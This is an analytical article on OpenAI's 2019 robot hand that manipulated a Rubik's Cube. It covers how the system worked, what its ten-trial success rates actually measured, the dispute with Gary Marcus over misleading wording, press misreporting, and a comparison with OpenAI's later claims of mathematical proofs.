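# Criticism and reception of OpenAI's Rubik's Cube robot hand

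## What the robot hand did and how it was tested

In October 2019 OpenAI, an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, announced that a five-fingered robot hand could solve a Rubik's Cube. Its engineers had used only simulation to train the software that moved the fingers. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and others called the announcement misleading, and OpenAI's researchers called that criticism unfair. Much of the argument is about which part of the machine did what, and about a test in which the best version of the system made ten attempts in each of two set-ups.

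OpenAI was then a research company with no products to sell. In March 2019 it said it had around 100 staff and would develop new AI technologies, not commercial products. A nonprofit board controlled the company, which capped investors' returns. Its stated mission was to make sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. In a July 2019 post, OpenAI described AGI as a system able to master more fields than any one person, each to the level of a world expert. It also announced a $1 billion investment from Microsoft in the post.

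OpenAI introduced Dactyl, its system for controlling a Shadow Dexterous Hand, in *Learning dexterity* (2018). The Shadow hand has 24 degrees of freedom, or independent ways of moving, compared with seven for a typical robot arm. In 2018 Dactyl could turn a solid block in its palm until a chosen face pointed up. OpenAI had been aiming to solve a Rubik's Cube since May 2017, according to its October 2019 announcement, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand*. A simulated hand solved the cube within two months, and the physical hand took two more years. The company chose the task because it believed that complex manipulation with a human-like hand would lay the foundation for general-purpose robots. Dmitry Berenson, a University of Michigan roboticist who was not involved in the work, told MIT Technology Review that turning the parts of a Rubik's Cube is much harder than turning a block (*A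 robot hand taught itself to solve a Rubik's Cube*, 2019).

### From the solver to the fingers

Dactyl used separate programs to work out which faces of the cube to turn and to turn them. Kociemba's algorithm, a conventional search program that involved no learning, worked out the turns. According to TU Berlin, the algorithm first brings the cube into a restricted set of positions, then finishes with a smaller set of moves that keep it within those positions, which leaves far fewer possibilities to search. In OpenAI's technical paper, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) wrote that existing software finds a solution easily and that their problem was sensing and control.

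The solver outputs a list of moves, such as "half turn of the left face". The team had found the top face far simpler to turn than any other, so the system broke each move into two kinds of goals. A flip turns the whole cube in the hand to bring another face to the top, and a face rotation is a quarter turn of the top face. A half turn of the left face therefore becomes one flip and two rotations.

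The system needed to track the cube and the fingers to carry out a goal. Three cameras, to the left, to the right and above, sent images to a neural network that estimated the cube's position and orientation. A motion capture system tracked small lights in the five fingertips. The control software used no data from touch sensors. The hand worked inside a cage that held all this equipment.

The angles of the six faces were harder to determine. The system needed to know each one to within a few degrees, because a partly turned face blocks the faces next to it, but the palm and fingers hid much of the cube. OpenAI dealt with this in two ways, and the success rates depend heavily on which one it used.

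For most experiments, the team used a Giiker cube, a commercial Bluetooth cube with internal sensors that measure the angle of each face. The retail version detects only full quarter turns. OpenAI replaced nearly everything except the outer pieces and improved the resolution to about 5 degrees. In checks on two of the rebuilt cubes, the average error was 5.9 degrees.

For the vision-only test the cameras supplied the face angles as well, and the cube had no electronics. The team still had to cut a corner off each centre sticker, because an intact sticker looks the same after a quarter turn and a single picture cannot show how far the face has turned in total. Even then the network could read a face's full angle only when that face was on top, and software kept a running count for the rest. On real images the best version of the network misjudged the top face's angle by about 14 degrees on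 average, measured against the Giiker cube's own readings. Akkaya and colleagues also tried a vision network with memory, which could in principle follow an unaltered cube, but they could not train it well enough in the time they had.

A second neural network moved the fingers. It received the positions, the face angles and the current goal, but not the colours of the cube or the rest of the solver's plan. It chose a small adjustment for each of 20 joints 12.5 times a second. OpenAI trained this network by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards. The network earned points for bringing the cube closer to the goal and a bonus of 5 for reaching it, and it lost 20 for dropping the cube. It trained for several months, entirely in a physics simulator. Engineers measured the real hand's joints to calibrate the simulated hand.

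Simulators get friction, elasticity and contact wrong, so a network that has mastered one simulation often fails on a real machine. In 2018 OpenAI addressed this with domain randomization, which trains a network on many simulations with randomly varied physics and appearance, so that reality resembles one more variation. Engineers had to set the range of each variation by hand. Automatic domain randomization (ADR), introduced in 2019, sets the ranges itself. Each property of the simulation, such as the size of the cube or the strength of gravity, takes a random value drawn uniformly between a lower and an upper bound. For the control network, both bounds start at the same calibrated value, so training begins in a single simulated world. The algorithm then repeatedly fixes one property at one of its bounds, lets the others vary and counts how many goals the network reaches in a row. After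 240 such runs at a given bound, it averages the counts. If the average is 20 or more, it moves the bound outwards by a small step; if the average is 10 or less, it moves the bound back in. The task therefore becomes more varied as the network improves. By the end of training, the simulated cube ranged from 4.9 to 6.6 centimetres across, and gravity ranged from about 60% to about 140% of its real strength.

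The control network also had a memory, which mattered because no single way of moving works in every one of these worlds. In 10,000 simulated trials, the first flip took longest. Later flips settled at about 4 seconds, roughly 1.6 seconds faster than the first, but the time jumped again when the researchers wiped the memory mid-trial. Akkaya and colleagues concluded that the network was inferring the physics of its surroundings during each trial.

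### The test

The physical test used one fixed scramble. The team drew it at random with the World Cube Association's official program for generating what the association calls fair scrambles, and said it had not picked the scramble for convenience. The scramble has 18 moves, eight of them half turns. To solve it, the hand had to complete 43 goals, made up of 26 face rotations and 17 flips.

Each trial began with a solved cube, which the hand had to scramble. Akkaya and colleagues treated this as equivalent to solving a scrambled cube because undoing a scramble takes the same number of quarter turns in reverse order, and the turns are no easier for the hand in one order than in the other. They noted one small exception, that a fully solved cube is slightly easier for the vision network to track. Starting from a solved cube also saved the staff from setting up the same scramble by hand before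 each trial and perhaps getting it wrong. The reasoning is sound for a test of handling, but the scramble supplied the list of moves, so the scored trials measured sensing and finger control and did not depend on the solver.

A trial ended in failure if the hand dropped the cube or spent 128 seconds on one goal without reaching it. If the hand completed all 43 goals, it began to reverse the sequence, and the trial stopped at 50. Testers could not put a dropped cube back and continue the trial, although OpenAI noted that the system can resume from any position if someone does. The team ran ten trials for each network and set two thresholds, 22 goals for half the scramble and 43 for all of it.

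The best of the four control networks that the team compared produced these results. The cameras supplied the cube's position in both rows.

| Source of face angles | Goals reached in each trial | Mean | Half the scramble | Full scramble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giiker cube | 50, 50, 42, 24, 22, 22, 21, 19, 13, 5 | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| Cameras (vision-only) | 31, 25, 21, 18, 17, 4, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

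The 60% and 20% success rates in OpenAI's announcement come from the trials with the Giiker cube. With cameras alone, the hand never completed the sequence, and in half the trials it failed within the first five goals.

The success rates depended heavily on single goals. With the Giiker cube, two trials ended at exactly 22, and the headline rate would have been 40% if each had failed one goal sooner. Two other trials stopped one goal short of a threshold, one at 21 and the other at 42, just before completing the full scramble.

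### What the percentages measure

Akkaya and colleagues equated half the scramble with solving a cube that needs 15 face rotations. That count is right, since the first eight moves contain 15 quarter turns, with seven flips between them. But such a cube is much less mixed up than a normal scrambled one. Tomas Rokicki and Morley Davidson proved in *God's Number is 26 in the Quarter-Turn Metric* (2014) that 26 quarter turns are enough to solve any position, and they estimated how many positions need each number of turns. Nearly all need between 19 and 22. By their counts, only about one position in 82,000 is within 15 turns of solved, so the 60% rate does not describe a randomly scrambled cube.

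The 20% rate, by contrast, is probably somewhat too low for an ordinary scrambled cube if the solver finds a solution shorter than 26 turns, but it is still a better guide than 60%. The hand did perform 26 quarter turns, the most that any position requires, and the announcement accordingly spoke of a maximally difficult scramble. But Rokicki and Davidson knew of only three positions, out of 43 quintillion, that require that many, so a random scramble will practically never produce one. The test position almost certainly had a shorter solution, and 26 was the length of the sequence that the official program had generated.

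Ten trials also leave wide margins. The usual way to express them is a 95% confidence interval, the range of underlying success rates that fit the observed count reasonably well. The intervals below are a calculation from the published counts, not figures from the paper. They use Wilson's formula, which suits small samples. For an observed share p in n trials, with z = 1.96, the limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

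Six successes in ten trials imply a true success rate of about 31% to 83%, two imply 6% to 51%, and none implies 0% to 28%. On the full scramble, the hand succeeded twice in ten trials with the Giiker cube and never in ten without it, a difference too small to be conclusive on its own. The average number of goals reached is more informative because it uses every trial in full. It was 26.8 with the Giiker cube and 12.8 without it, a gap of more than twice its standard error, so the cube's sensors very likely helped. Every trial used the same scramble, so these margins don't account for how results might differ on others.

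The 20% success rate looks better when converted to a rate per goal, a calculation that is also not the paper's own. If the 43 goals were independent and equally reliable, each would need about a 96% chance of success for the hand to complete them all in 20% of trials. The rate across the full set of Giiker trials was similar, at 97%, with 268 goals reached and eight failures. In the vision-only trials it was 93%, which would give a complete scramble only about one time in 25. Because small error rates compound over a long sequence, the hand would have to succeed at about 99.8% of its goals to finish nine scrambles in ten.

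OpenAI reported that the network was much more likely to fail during the first few rotations and flips, while it was still adjusting to the physical hand. The vision-only trials were consistent with this, as five of the ten ended almost immediately. Akkaya and colleagues also saw the hand drop the cube more often after being stuck on one rotation for a while. They guessed that the network had by then "forgotten" how the cube behaves in a flip.

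The hand corrected many of its own mistakes. When it turned the wrong face, it usually turned it back and tried again, and when the whole cube slipped, it shifted its grip. The researchers put a rubber glove on the hand, tied fingers together, covered the hand with a blanket, and prodded the cube with a pen and a toy giraffe. The hand's training had included none of these conditions, but it still managed several flips and rotations under each. These trials show that the system tolerated some interference, but not how much its success rate fell, because the team did not score them.

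OpenAI also published an uncut video, separate from the ten-trial test, in which the hand solves a cube from a random scramble. Scholastic, in *Robot vs. Rubik's Cube*, described a similar demonstration that took four minutes. That is faster than the average pace of the Giiker trials, 6.6 seconds for a flip and 11.8 for a rotation, at which the 43 goals of the test scramble would take about seven minutes. The video is good evidence that the hand could solve a scrambled cube from start to finish, but only the ten-trial test measured how often it could do so.

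## Whether the announcement was misleading

On 19 October 2019, four days after the announcement, Gary Marcus posted an image on Twitter comparing what OpenAI had said and implied with what it had done. He called the company's blog post misleading and wrote that most of the differences would not be obvious to people outside the field. According to *Rubik's Cube Solving Robot Hand Sparks Debate in the AI Community* (Wiltz, 2019), his main objection was that the hand relied on an existing algorithm instead of working out the solution itself. Marcus also criticized the 20% success rate, the alterations to the hand and the cube, and the lack of evidence that the skill would carry over to other objects.

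Gary Marcus set out the complaint in late November in an essay for The Gradient, *An Epidemic of AI Misinformation*. He wrote that OpenAI's "somewhat misleading video and blog" had led many people to think that the system had learned which faces to turn and when. A conventional algorithm from 1992 chose those moves. He added that viewers of the video could easily miss that the cube contained Bluetooth sensors and that the hand solved at most 20% of fully scrambled cubes.

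Marcus called the research "impressive, but mischaracterized" and proposed the title "manipulating a Rubik's cube using reinforcement learning", or something like "progress in manipulation with dextrous robotic hands". Anima Anandkumar, a machine learning researcher at Caltech, fully agreed and warned that hype would hurt real research. She had already complained of misinformation about GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI had at first withheld as too risky. Tim Miller of the University of Melbourne listed the old search algorithm, the special cube and a claim that the hand dropped the cube 80% of the time, and concluded, "Impressive, but doesn't match the hype".

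### OpenAI's defence

The blog post contained much of what the critics wanted people to know. Akkaya and colleagues named Kociemba's algorithm as the source of the solution steps and gave both success rates. They explained in a footnote that they had concentrated on perception and handling because those are still difficult for machines. Liang and Kurenkov likewise wrote in *OpenAI's dexterous robotic hand* that both the blog post and the paper presented the project as one about handling the cube, with an existing solver supplying the moves.

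Wojciech Zaremba, OpenAI's co-founder and head of robotics, answered Marcus's points one by one on Twitter. He said the team also had results without the sensors, but that they were weaker. He said the limit was how well the software could determine the cube's state from camera images, and that this should be possible to improve.

Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, was less patient. The Next Web quoted him as "surprised and saddened" by "all the bad faith criticism". Marcus replied, "It's not bad faith, it's facts", and said that he had been puncturing hype for 30 years, not just since he had a book out. His book, *Rebooting AI*, had come out that autumn, and he also ran a company, Robust.AI. Like OpenAI, he had reasons to want attention, but that doesn't affect whether his points were accurate. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chairman and chief technology officer, dismissed the criticism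 as unjustified and wrote on Reddit that the company was asking journalists to correct inaccurate stories.

Some onlookers thought Marcus was more misleading than OpenAI. Wiltz reported that a Reddit user, in the most upvoted comment on a thread about the dispute, called Marcus's summary "much more misleading than the blog post". *Timeline & Review of OpenAI's Robotic Hand Project* (2019), published by the computer hardware company Exxact, made the case in more detail. According to the review, three of Marcus's seven criticisms restated the point about the solver, which OpenAI had mentioned prominently in both the blog post and the paper. Another group had used the same language as OpenAI for similar work on a simulated two-by-two cube. The reviewer concluded that interested readers were unlikely to misunderstand it.

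Whether the announcement was misleading depends on which parts of it people read. OpenAI described the work in a tweet, a video, a blog post and a paper, which differed greatly in how much detail they gave.

| OpenAI's text | The solver | The success rates | The sensors in the cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening tweet | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Video | Absent | Not obvious, according to Marcus | Not obvious, according to Marcus |
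| Blog post | Named in the text and a footnote | Both given | Listed among the prototypes, with no link to the success rates |
| Paper | Named, with a statement that finding the solution was not the key problem | Given for each set-up | Described in detail and matched to each result |

Many people probably saw only the top of this list. Vicki Boykis, a data scientist, reproduced the tweets in *I spent $1 billion and all I got was a Rubik's cube* (2019) and admitted she had glanced at them for two seconds before sharing one.

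### Two meanings of "solve"

Solving a Rubik's Cube can mean working out the moves or physically bringing the cube to its solved state. Akkaya and colleagues used the physical sense in their paper, counting a cube as solved once every face was a single colour. The paper's title is true in that sense, because the hand did finish some cubes.

The opening sentence of the blog post is harder to defend. OpenAI wrote that it had trained "a pair of neural networks to solve the Rubik's Cube", but neither network chose which faces to turn. Further down, in a passage about dropped cubes, Akkaya and colleagues described their network as "capable of solving the Rubik's Cube from any initial condition", which was true only of the whole system, including the solver.

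OpenAI went further in the video, leaving out the solver entirely. Alex Irpan, a robot-learning researcher, transcribed part of the narration on his blog. The speaker says that OpenAI "trained an algorithm to solve the Rubik's Cube one-handed" without telling it how the hand needed to move the cube. The speaker adds that the system had to learn by itself about the friction on the fingers, how easily the faces turn, gravity and the cube's weight. These are all physical factors, and the system did learn to cope with them, but a viewer had no reason to suspect that a separate program was choosing the moves. Irpan called the narration consistent with the truth but open to interpretations "stronger than the truth". He guessed at once that OpenAI had used a solver, because he thought doing without one would have been silly, but he expected people who saw only the video to be confused.

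OpenAI added to the ambiguity by telling journalists that a cube has about 43 quintillion possible scrambles while explaining how hard it is to solve one with a single hand. The number of scrambles greatly affects the difficulty of searching for a solution but has very little effect on the difficulty of manipulating the cube, because the fingers perform the same flips and quarter turns whichever scramble they start from.

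Computers could already learn to find the moves, so OpenAI's use of Kociemba's algorithm did not hide a failure. In 2018 Stephen McAleer and colleagues had trained a system called DeepCube to do it by reinforcement learning. Two weeks before OpenAI's announcement, UC Irvine reported in *UCI group develops deep learning approach for Rubik’s cube* (2019) that a group including McAleer had published a learned solver that needed about 20 moves for a typical cube. OpenAI could have replaced Kociemba's algorithm with a program like that, but the hand would have performed no better, since its task was only to carry out the moves.

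Learned solvers already existed, which also weakens the defence that nobody could have misread the wording. Readers who knew about DeepCube had good reason to take "neural networks to solve the Rubik's Cube" literally, because other researchers had recently built such a solver, while other readers could mistake the hand for the first such system. Even The Next Web's writer, who explained the solver correctly, wrote that solving the puzzle with neural networks would have been new as far as they knew.

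How much the solver matters depends on which claim is in dispute. For Irpan, the achievement was getting a hand trained in simulation to work in reality, and the solver did not make the cube easier to handle. He wrote that from a robotics perspective the issue "really, really doesn't matter". Marcus objected to how OpenAI described the system. He had long favoured hybrid systems, which combine learning with conventional programs that manipulate symbols, and OpenAI had built one. By crediting the result to neural networks, the company also credited them with working out the moves, which most people think of as the intelligent part of the task. His criticism of the wording is fair, but it does not reduce what the hand did.

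The evidence that people misunderstood the announcement is anecdotal but easy to find. The Washington Post had to correct a story on this point. Ten days after the announcement, in an article about the controversy, Wiltz still told readers that OpenAI had taught an AI "the rules and methods of solving a cube" in simulation. If a technology journalist could read both sides and still get that impression, Exxact was too confident that interested readers would not.

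### The success rates

Early in OpenAI's blog post, Akkaya and colleagues wrote that the robot "solves the Rubik's Cube 60% of the time" and managed only 20% for a "maximally difficult" scramble. Both figures came from one ordinary random scramble, with 60% the rate for half of it and 20% the rate for the whole. But a reader would naturally take 60% as the usual rate and 20% as the rate for rare, extreme cases. Near the end of the post, the team explained that the higher rate applied to "simpler scrambles" that take 15 rotations to undo, but they did not say how unusual such scrambles are.

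When OpenAI wrote "maximally difficult", it confused the length of the test sequence, 26 quarter turns, with the difficulty of the resulting position. Akkaya and colleagues gave the missing context in the paper, noting that almost all solutions will take fewer turns.

The published trials suggest a success rate of around 30% for a typically scrambled cube, though this is a rough estimate from the trial counts and not a figure from the paper. The shortest solution is typically 19 to 22 quarter turns, which would take about 31 to 36 goals if flips were needed in the same proportion as in the test. Three of the ten trials with the Giiker cube got that far. A practical solver often returns a longer solution, which would lower the rate.

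Specialists misread the figures too. Irpan, who had read the paper closely enough to object to its sensors, still described 60% as the rate for "average scrambles". *Cube Controversy*, an item published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, gave 20% as the rate for solutions of "26 rotations or more", although no position needs more than 26. Both articles criticize OpenAI, so a wish to flatter the company doesn't explain the errors. The success rates are therefore a stronger example of misleading wording than the solver, even though Marcus gave the solver more space. A careful reader of the blog post could find the correct account of the solver, but could still be misled by the 60% rate about how well the hand performed.

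The critics also made a smaller mistake. The hand failed to complete the full scramble in eight of ten trials with the Giiker cube, but Miller said that it dropped the cube 80% of the time. Some of the failures may have been timeouts, since the published counts do not show why each trial ended.

### The sensors

The two sides disagreed most directly about the cube's internal sensors. Marcus wrote that without sensors, the "success rate was zero" for a "fully unscrambled cube". Zaremba answered, "Not true Gary."

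Marcus's wording was awkward, but he most likely meant trials in which the hand had to complete the whole scramble. If so, he was right about the published test, in which the hand never finished in ten attempts with cameras alone. Zaremba may have had the half scramble in mind, which the hand completed in two of the ten trials. He may also have meant that the hand had solved a cube without sensors on some other occasion, or that ten failures do not prove a true rate of zero. Any of these would make his reply defensible, though a number or a video would have settled the matter better than a flat denial. None of them makes Marcus's figure wrong as a report of the paper's results.

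OpenAI had a good technical reason to use the sensors. Akkaya and colleagues explained that they wanted to test the control network without the vision network's errors, and that they had needed a way to keep working on control while the vision software was unfinished. They called the Giiker cube a stepping stone and wrote that their long-term aim was to use vision alone on a standard cube. A Reddit user whom Wiltz quoted argued instead that working out an object's state is a fundamental part of handling it, so the results with sensors showed only that the hand would have worked if its vision had.

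Both arguments are reasonable, but they concern the research. A plainer problem is that OpenAI did not say in the blog post that the 60% and 20% rates came from the cube with sensors. Irpan searched the post for this and could not find it. Before reading the paper, he had assumed that cameras supplied the angles of the faces. He had not minded the use of a solver, but he wrote that he did care about this.

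Details in the post made his assumption more likely. Akkaya and colleagues listed five versions of the cube in a table, including the Giiker cube with its built-in sensors and a regular cube that used vision for everything. They introduced the custom versions as stepping stones "towards ultimately solving a regular Rubik's Cube". In a footnote to that sentence, they wrote that "the only modification we made" was to cut a small piece from each centre sticker. This is accurate for the regular cube, but a reader who had just seen the success rates would probably conclude that the hand had achieved them with that cube.

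The same objection applies less strongly to the changes to the hand. OpenAI wrote in the post that its hardware was not new and that the hand had been around for 15 years. But Akkaya and colleagues reported in the paper that they had moved the motion-capture lights and their cables inside the fingers, extended the rubber on the fingertips for a better grip, and enlarged a pulley in the wrist, which more than tripled the life of a tendon. Most of these changes made the hand more reliable without giving it new abilities, so leaving them out of a blog post was a reasonable simplification. In 2023, Marcus misremembered part of the set-up, describing the cube as fitted with sensors and LEDs, when the lights that the motion capture system tracked during the test were in the fingers.

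### Whether OpenAI meant to mislead

These texts show what OpenAI disclosed and what readers were likely to conclude, but they are only indirect evidence of what the company intended. When Irpan first heard the narration, he thought the confusion might be deliberate. He observed that people's views on this depended almost entirely on whether they already trusted OpenAI's publicity. He believed the company had acted in good faith but had simplified so much that it lost important details, as happens in many scientific abstracts.

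The handling of "maximally difficult" fits his view, because the same mistake appears in the paper. Akkaya and colleagues described the 20% rate as the rate for a cube that requires 26 rotations, in the same paragraph where they remarked that almost no cube does. If publicity staff had invented the phrase to improve a poor result, the paper would probably be free of the mistake, so the researchers seem to have been confused themselves. They also published the complete failure of the vision-only trials in the same table as their best result, which they would be unlikely to do if they hoped to hide it.

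The omission about the sensors is harder to explain as a mistake, because the team knew that the hand did much worse without them and could have said so in one more sentence in the blog post. The omission also made the result look better, as did giving 60% as the general success rate and leaving the solver out of the video. This can happen without any plan to deceive if the people who write and edit an announcement keep choosing the simpler and more impressive of two true statements. But the critics could be right about the effect even if OpenAI's motives were not bad. Sutskever's charge of bad faith did not address their factual points, and the company kept the title that Marcus had asked it to change.

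## How the press reported it and what that showed about demonstrations

Many people learned about the robot hand from news stories published on 15 October 2019, the same day as the paper. OpenAI had briefed journalists beforehand. According to Liang and Kurenkov, the company tended to share its work with reporters before most researchers had seen it, so that articles and research would appear together. An early briefing gives reporters time to read a long technical paper and call outside experts, but it also means the first stories reach the public before other researchers can respond. Marcus posted his criticism four days later, after much of the coverage was out.

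VentureBeat published a thorough article on the first day. Its reporter named the solver, described the sensors in the Giiker cube and gave both success rates, and even included the second-best network, which completed the full scramble in only 10% of trials. But VentureBeat wrote that OpenAI had moved its software to a real hand "without sacrificing accuracy or robustness", and gave no success rate in simulation for comparison. It described ten trials "repeated 10 times per policy", which would mean 100 trials for each network, but the team ran only ten. The article also left out the result of the vision-only test.

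MIT Technology Review reported fewer facts and more doubts. According to its headline, the hand had "taught itself" after "creating its own training regime", although engineers wrote the rules that ADR followed to widen the simulation. The magazine left out the solver, the sensors and the success rates, so its readers didn't learn that the hand usually failed to finish a full scramble. It also reported that the hand had completed the task in a rubber glove, when OpenAI had said only that the hand managed most flips and rotations in such conditions, "though not at peak performance". Yet it gave a lot of space to Dmitry Berenson and to Leslie Kaelbling, a roboticist at MIT, who both gave good reasons to doubt that the work would lead to general-purpose robots, as OpenAI planned.

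The New York Times asked in its headline whether the feat proved anything and called it "a stunt". It also reported that the system had learned to solve the cube largely on its own, which was true of the finger movements but not of the choice of moves. Wired, under the headline *Why Solving a Rubik's Cube Does Not Signal Robot Supremacy*, counted all eight failed trials as dropped cubes, as Tim Miller did on Twitter. The BBC's main story was the most careful about evidence. It said the BBC had been unable to verify the hand's performance independently and that the paper had not been peer reviewed, though the experts it consulted did not dispute the details. The BBC's short item for children, *The robot that can solve a Rubik's cube*, left out these cautions and did not mention a solver or a success rate.

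The Next Web criticized OpenAI's wording, but its own report was inaccurate. It gave the training time as "more than 10,000 hours", or about 14 months, when the simulated experience came to about 13,000 years. It also claimed that the hand "could just as easily be tasked with juggling tomatoes", which went beyond anything OpenAI had tested. Tiernan Ray of ZDNet, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's AI-Powered Robot Learned How To Solve a Rubik's Cube One-Handed*, complained on the first day that "just what is new here, if anything" had got lost. He identified ADR as the real innovation.

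In OpenAI's blog post, Akkaya and colleagues thanked two of the sceptics, Kaelbling and the UC Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg, for comments on drafts. Kaelbling still told Wired that the approach needed too much training to be a likely route to general-purpose robots. Goldberg said the work was not "total hype", but he expected people to watch the video and assume that the hand would soon be shuffling cards, which he said it would not. Like Marcus, he was worried about what the public would infer from the video, and he did not question whether the result was real.

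### One error, from a newspaper to a school magazine

The Washington Post made the best-known mistake in a story headlined *This robotic hand learned to solve a Rubik's Cube on its own*, with the addition "just like a human". The story reported that OpenAI's researchers said they did not "explicitly program" the machine to solve the puzzle. Marcus, who quoted the story in his essay for The Gradient, called this "at best unclear". The claim would have been true of the finger movements, but not of the puzzle, which Kociemba's algorithm solved.

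OpenAI had also encouraged the comparison with people. Its video included footage of babies, and its blog post said children need several years to become dexterous enough to solve a cube with one hand. The robot's training involved 13,000 years of simulated practice, far more than any child gets, so the two kinds of learning have little in common beyond trial and error.

The Post later published a correction, explaining that OpenAI had focused on physical manipulation, not on solving the puzzle. It is unclear whether this was in response to the requests Brockman had mentioned on Reddit. Marcus complained in his essay that researchers often respond to misreporting with silence or even quiet approval, but OpenAI did better in this case.

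Other outlets made the same mistake. On the day of the announcement, SiliconANGLE reported in *OpenAI uses new simulation technique to teach a robot* (2019) that the hand had "figured out" the cube "without instructions from a human". VentureBeat's reporter avoided the error that same day, so a journalist who read the paper could get it right. But several writers made the error, and the most likely common cause is OpenAI's own presentation.

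The error kept appearing after the Post's correction. In December, Scholastic told students that the team had built a system that "could learn to solve the cube largely on its own", much as The New York Times had put it. In January 2020 Science World, another Scholastic magazine, went further, telling pupils that the robot had "figured out how to do it" and that its learned strategies let it solve a cube in just 20 moves, while people usually need at least 50. The number of moves depends on the solver, so the magazine credited the neural network with the one part of the job that involved no learning.

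### Marcus's questions for readers

In his essay, Marcus gave the cube as one of three recent examples of misleading coverage. In another, The Economist published an interview with GPT-2 and described the answers as "unedited", although a journalist had chosen each one from five options. The third was coverage of neural networks in physics. One network, according to a news report, solved the three-body problem 100 million times faster than existing methods, but it only approximated a much simplified version of the problem. Marcus argued that journalists and scientists have little reason to correct the record, because the public enjoys stories of revolution and researchers gain funding and status from publicity.

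Marcus's most striking figure was about GPT-2. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson praised the Economist interview on Twitter and later posted a correction, but people retweeted the original about 75 times as often as the correction. Marcus suspected that the Post's correction also reached few of the people its story had misled, but he had no numbers to show it. The school magazines' coverage is consistent with his suspicion, though their writers may never have seen the Post's story.

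Marcus feared that a long run of broken promises would make investors and governments lose faith and bring on another "AI winter", a collapse in funding like the one that began in 1974. No such collapse had come by late 2026. His practical advice doesn't depend on that forecast. He repeated six questions from *Rebooting AI*, which he had written with the computer scientist Ernest Davis, and he wanted researchers to answer them in their papers as well:

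- What does the system actually do, once the rhetoric is gone?
- How general is the result?
- Is there a demo that readers can try for themselves?
- If the system is supposedly better than humans, which humans, and by how much?
- How far does success at this task go towards genuine AI?
- How robust is the system?

Marcus illustrated the question about generality by asking whether a Rubik's Cube system could open bottles, and how much retraining that would take. Readers could have worked out what the hand did from VentureBeat's report, and MIT Technology Review's included expert opinion on how far the result would generalize. Hardly anyone could try the system, because that required a Shadow hand, a cage of cameras and a rebuilt cube, so the public had only OpenAI's video and its account of its own tests.

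### What a demonstration can prove

On the day of the announcement, Zachary Lipton, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote on Twitter that the research was interesting and that he generally thought "demos are terrific". He objected to "weapons-grade press releases" as the main channel for spreading research. He told The New York Times that the public finds it difficult to understand what is happening in AI and what they should be concerned about. On this view, a demonstration does harm when the company's own description of it reaches millions of people before other researchers can examine it.

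Other critics saw a pattern in OpenAI's publicity. In a popular comment on Hacker News, a technology forum, one user wrote that OpenAI takes an impressive result, exaggerates it, waits for the press to repeat the exaggeration, and then gets more attention when experts object. The commenter's examples included OpenAI's warnings about GPT-2. Marcus gave another example from the same autumn, in which Brockman tweeted one judge's fairly kind verdict on an essay written by GPT-2 but left out other judges' much harsher comments. *Cube Controversy* was more favorable, praising OpenAI's choice of problems and its elegant solutions, but also noted complaints that the company's presentation led the public to mistake incremental developments for revolutionary ones.

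Boykis suggested that OpenAI might have to produce more attention-grabbing results to satisfy Microsoft after its $1 billion investment. The project began two years before the investment, so this can't explain why OpenAI took on the cube. It could have affected how the company promoted the result, but Boykis offered no direct evidence that it did.

OpenAI has a good defence. A physical demonstration is hard to fake, and OpenAI published a real-time video of a complete solve that it said "was not edited in any way". It released the paper, which included the failed trials, on the same day, and critics took many of their facts from it.

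Journalists and the public misunderstood how often the hand fails, whether the cube contains sensors and which program chooses the moves. A viewer can't tell any of this from the video. The paper explained all three points, but only to people able and willing to read it, so publishing it protected specialists from being misled much better than it protected everyone else.

### Later announcements in mathematics

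OpenAI's later announcements about mathematics are a useful comparison with the robot hand because outsiders can check a proof without the company's equipment. This comparison is an interpretation and does not come from the reports about those announcements.

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", a set of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Nusca (2025) recounted in *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* that Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that tracks the problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found existing papers with solutions that Bloom didn't know about. Weil's post disappeared, and OpenAI staff who had amplified it apologized. The Decoder noted that the phrase "found solutions" was ambiguous, since it can mean working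 out an answer or locating a published one. "Solve" was similarly ambiguous in OpenAI's 2019 Rubik's Cube claim, but Weil's claim was worse because it was false on either reading, as the problems had already been solved. It was also disproved faster, since anyone could look up the papers.

OpenAI took more care with its next big claim. In May 2026, one of its models disproved an 80-year-old geometry conjecture by Erdős. OpenAI announced that outside mathematicians had checked the proof and written a companion paper explaining it. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Claims General-Purpose AI Solved an 80-Year Mathematical Problem*, the company released this validation after earlier missteps over mathematical claims.

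Marcus responded much as he had in 2019, accepting the result and questioning what people would conclude from it. In *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*, he called the result "clearly impressive" but pointed out that outsiders did not know how the model had been trained, how general its ability was or how many attempts had failed. "We have a numerator but not a denominator," he wrote. Outsiders could verify the proof but could not see the failed attempts. For the robot hand, OpenAI had published the outcome of every scored trial, but outsiders had no practical way to repeat the trials.

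By August, OpenAI was adding computer-checked proofs, supplying them for the results in its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. The proofs were in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step, so readers no longer have to trust the company or a panel of experts to know that such a proof is valid. Willison (2026) noticed that OpenAI had still not said how many problems it had tried without success.

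A valid proof can still be hard to understand. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen complained that the central idea of one paper was buried deep in the text and that the Lean version "doesn't give me any understanding". A computer check also can't settle who deserves credit. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) described how questions about outside mathematicians' unpublished research clouded OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. Proofs can also serve as advertising, as the robot hand did. According to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, OpenAI timed one proof to coincide with a model's public release.

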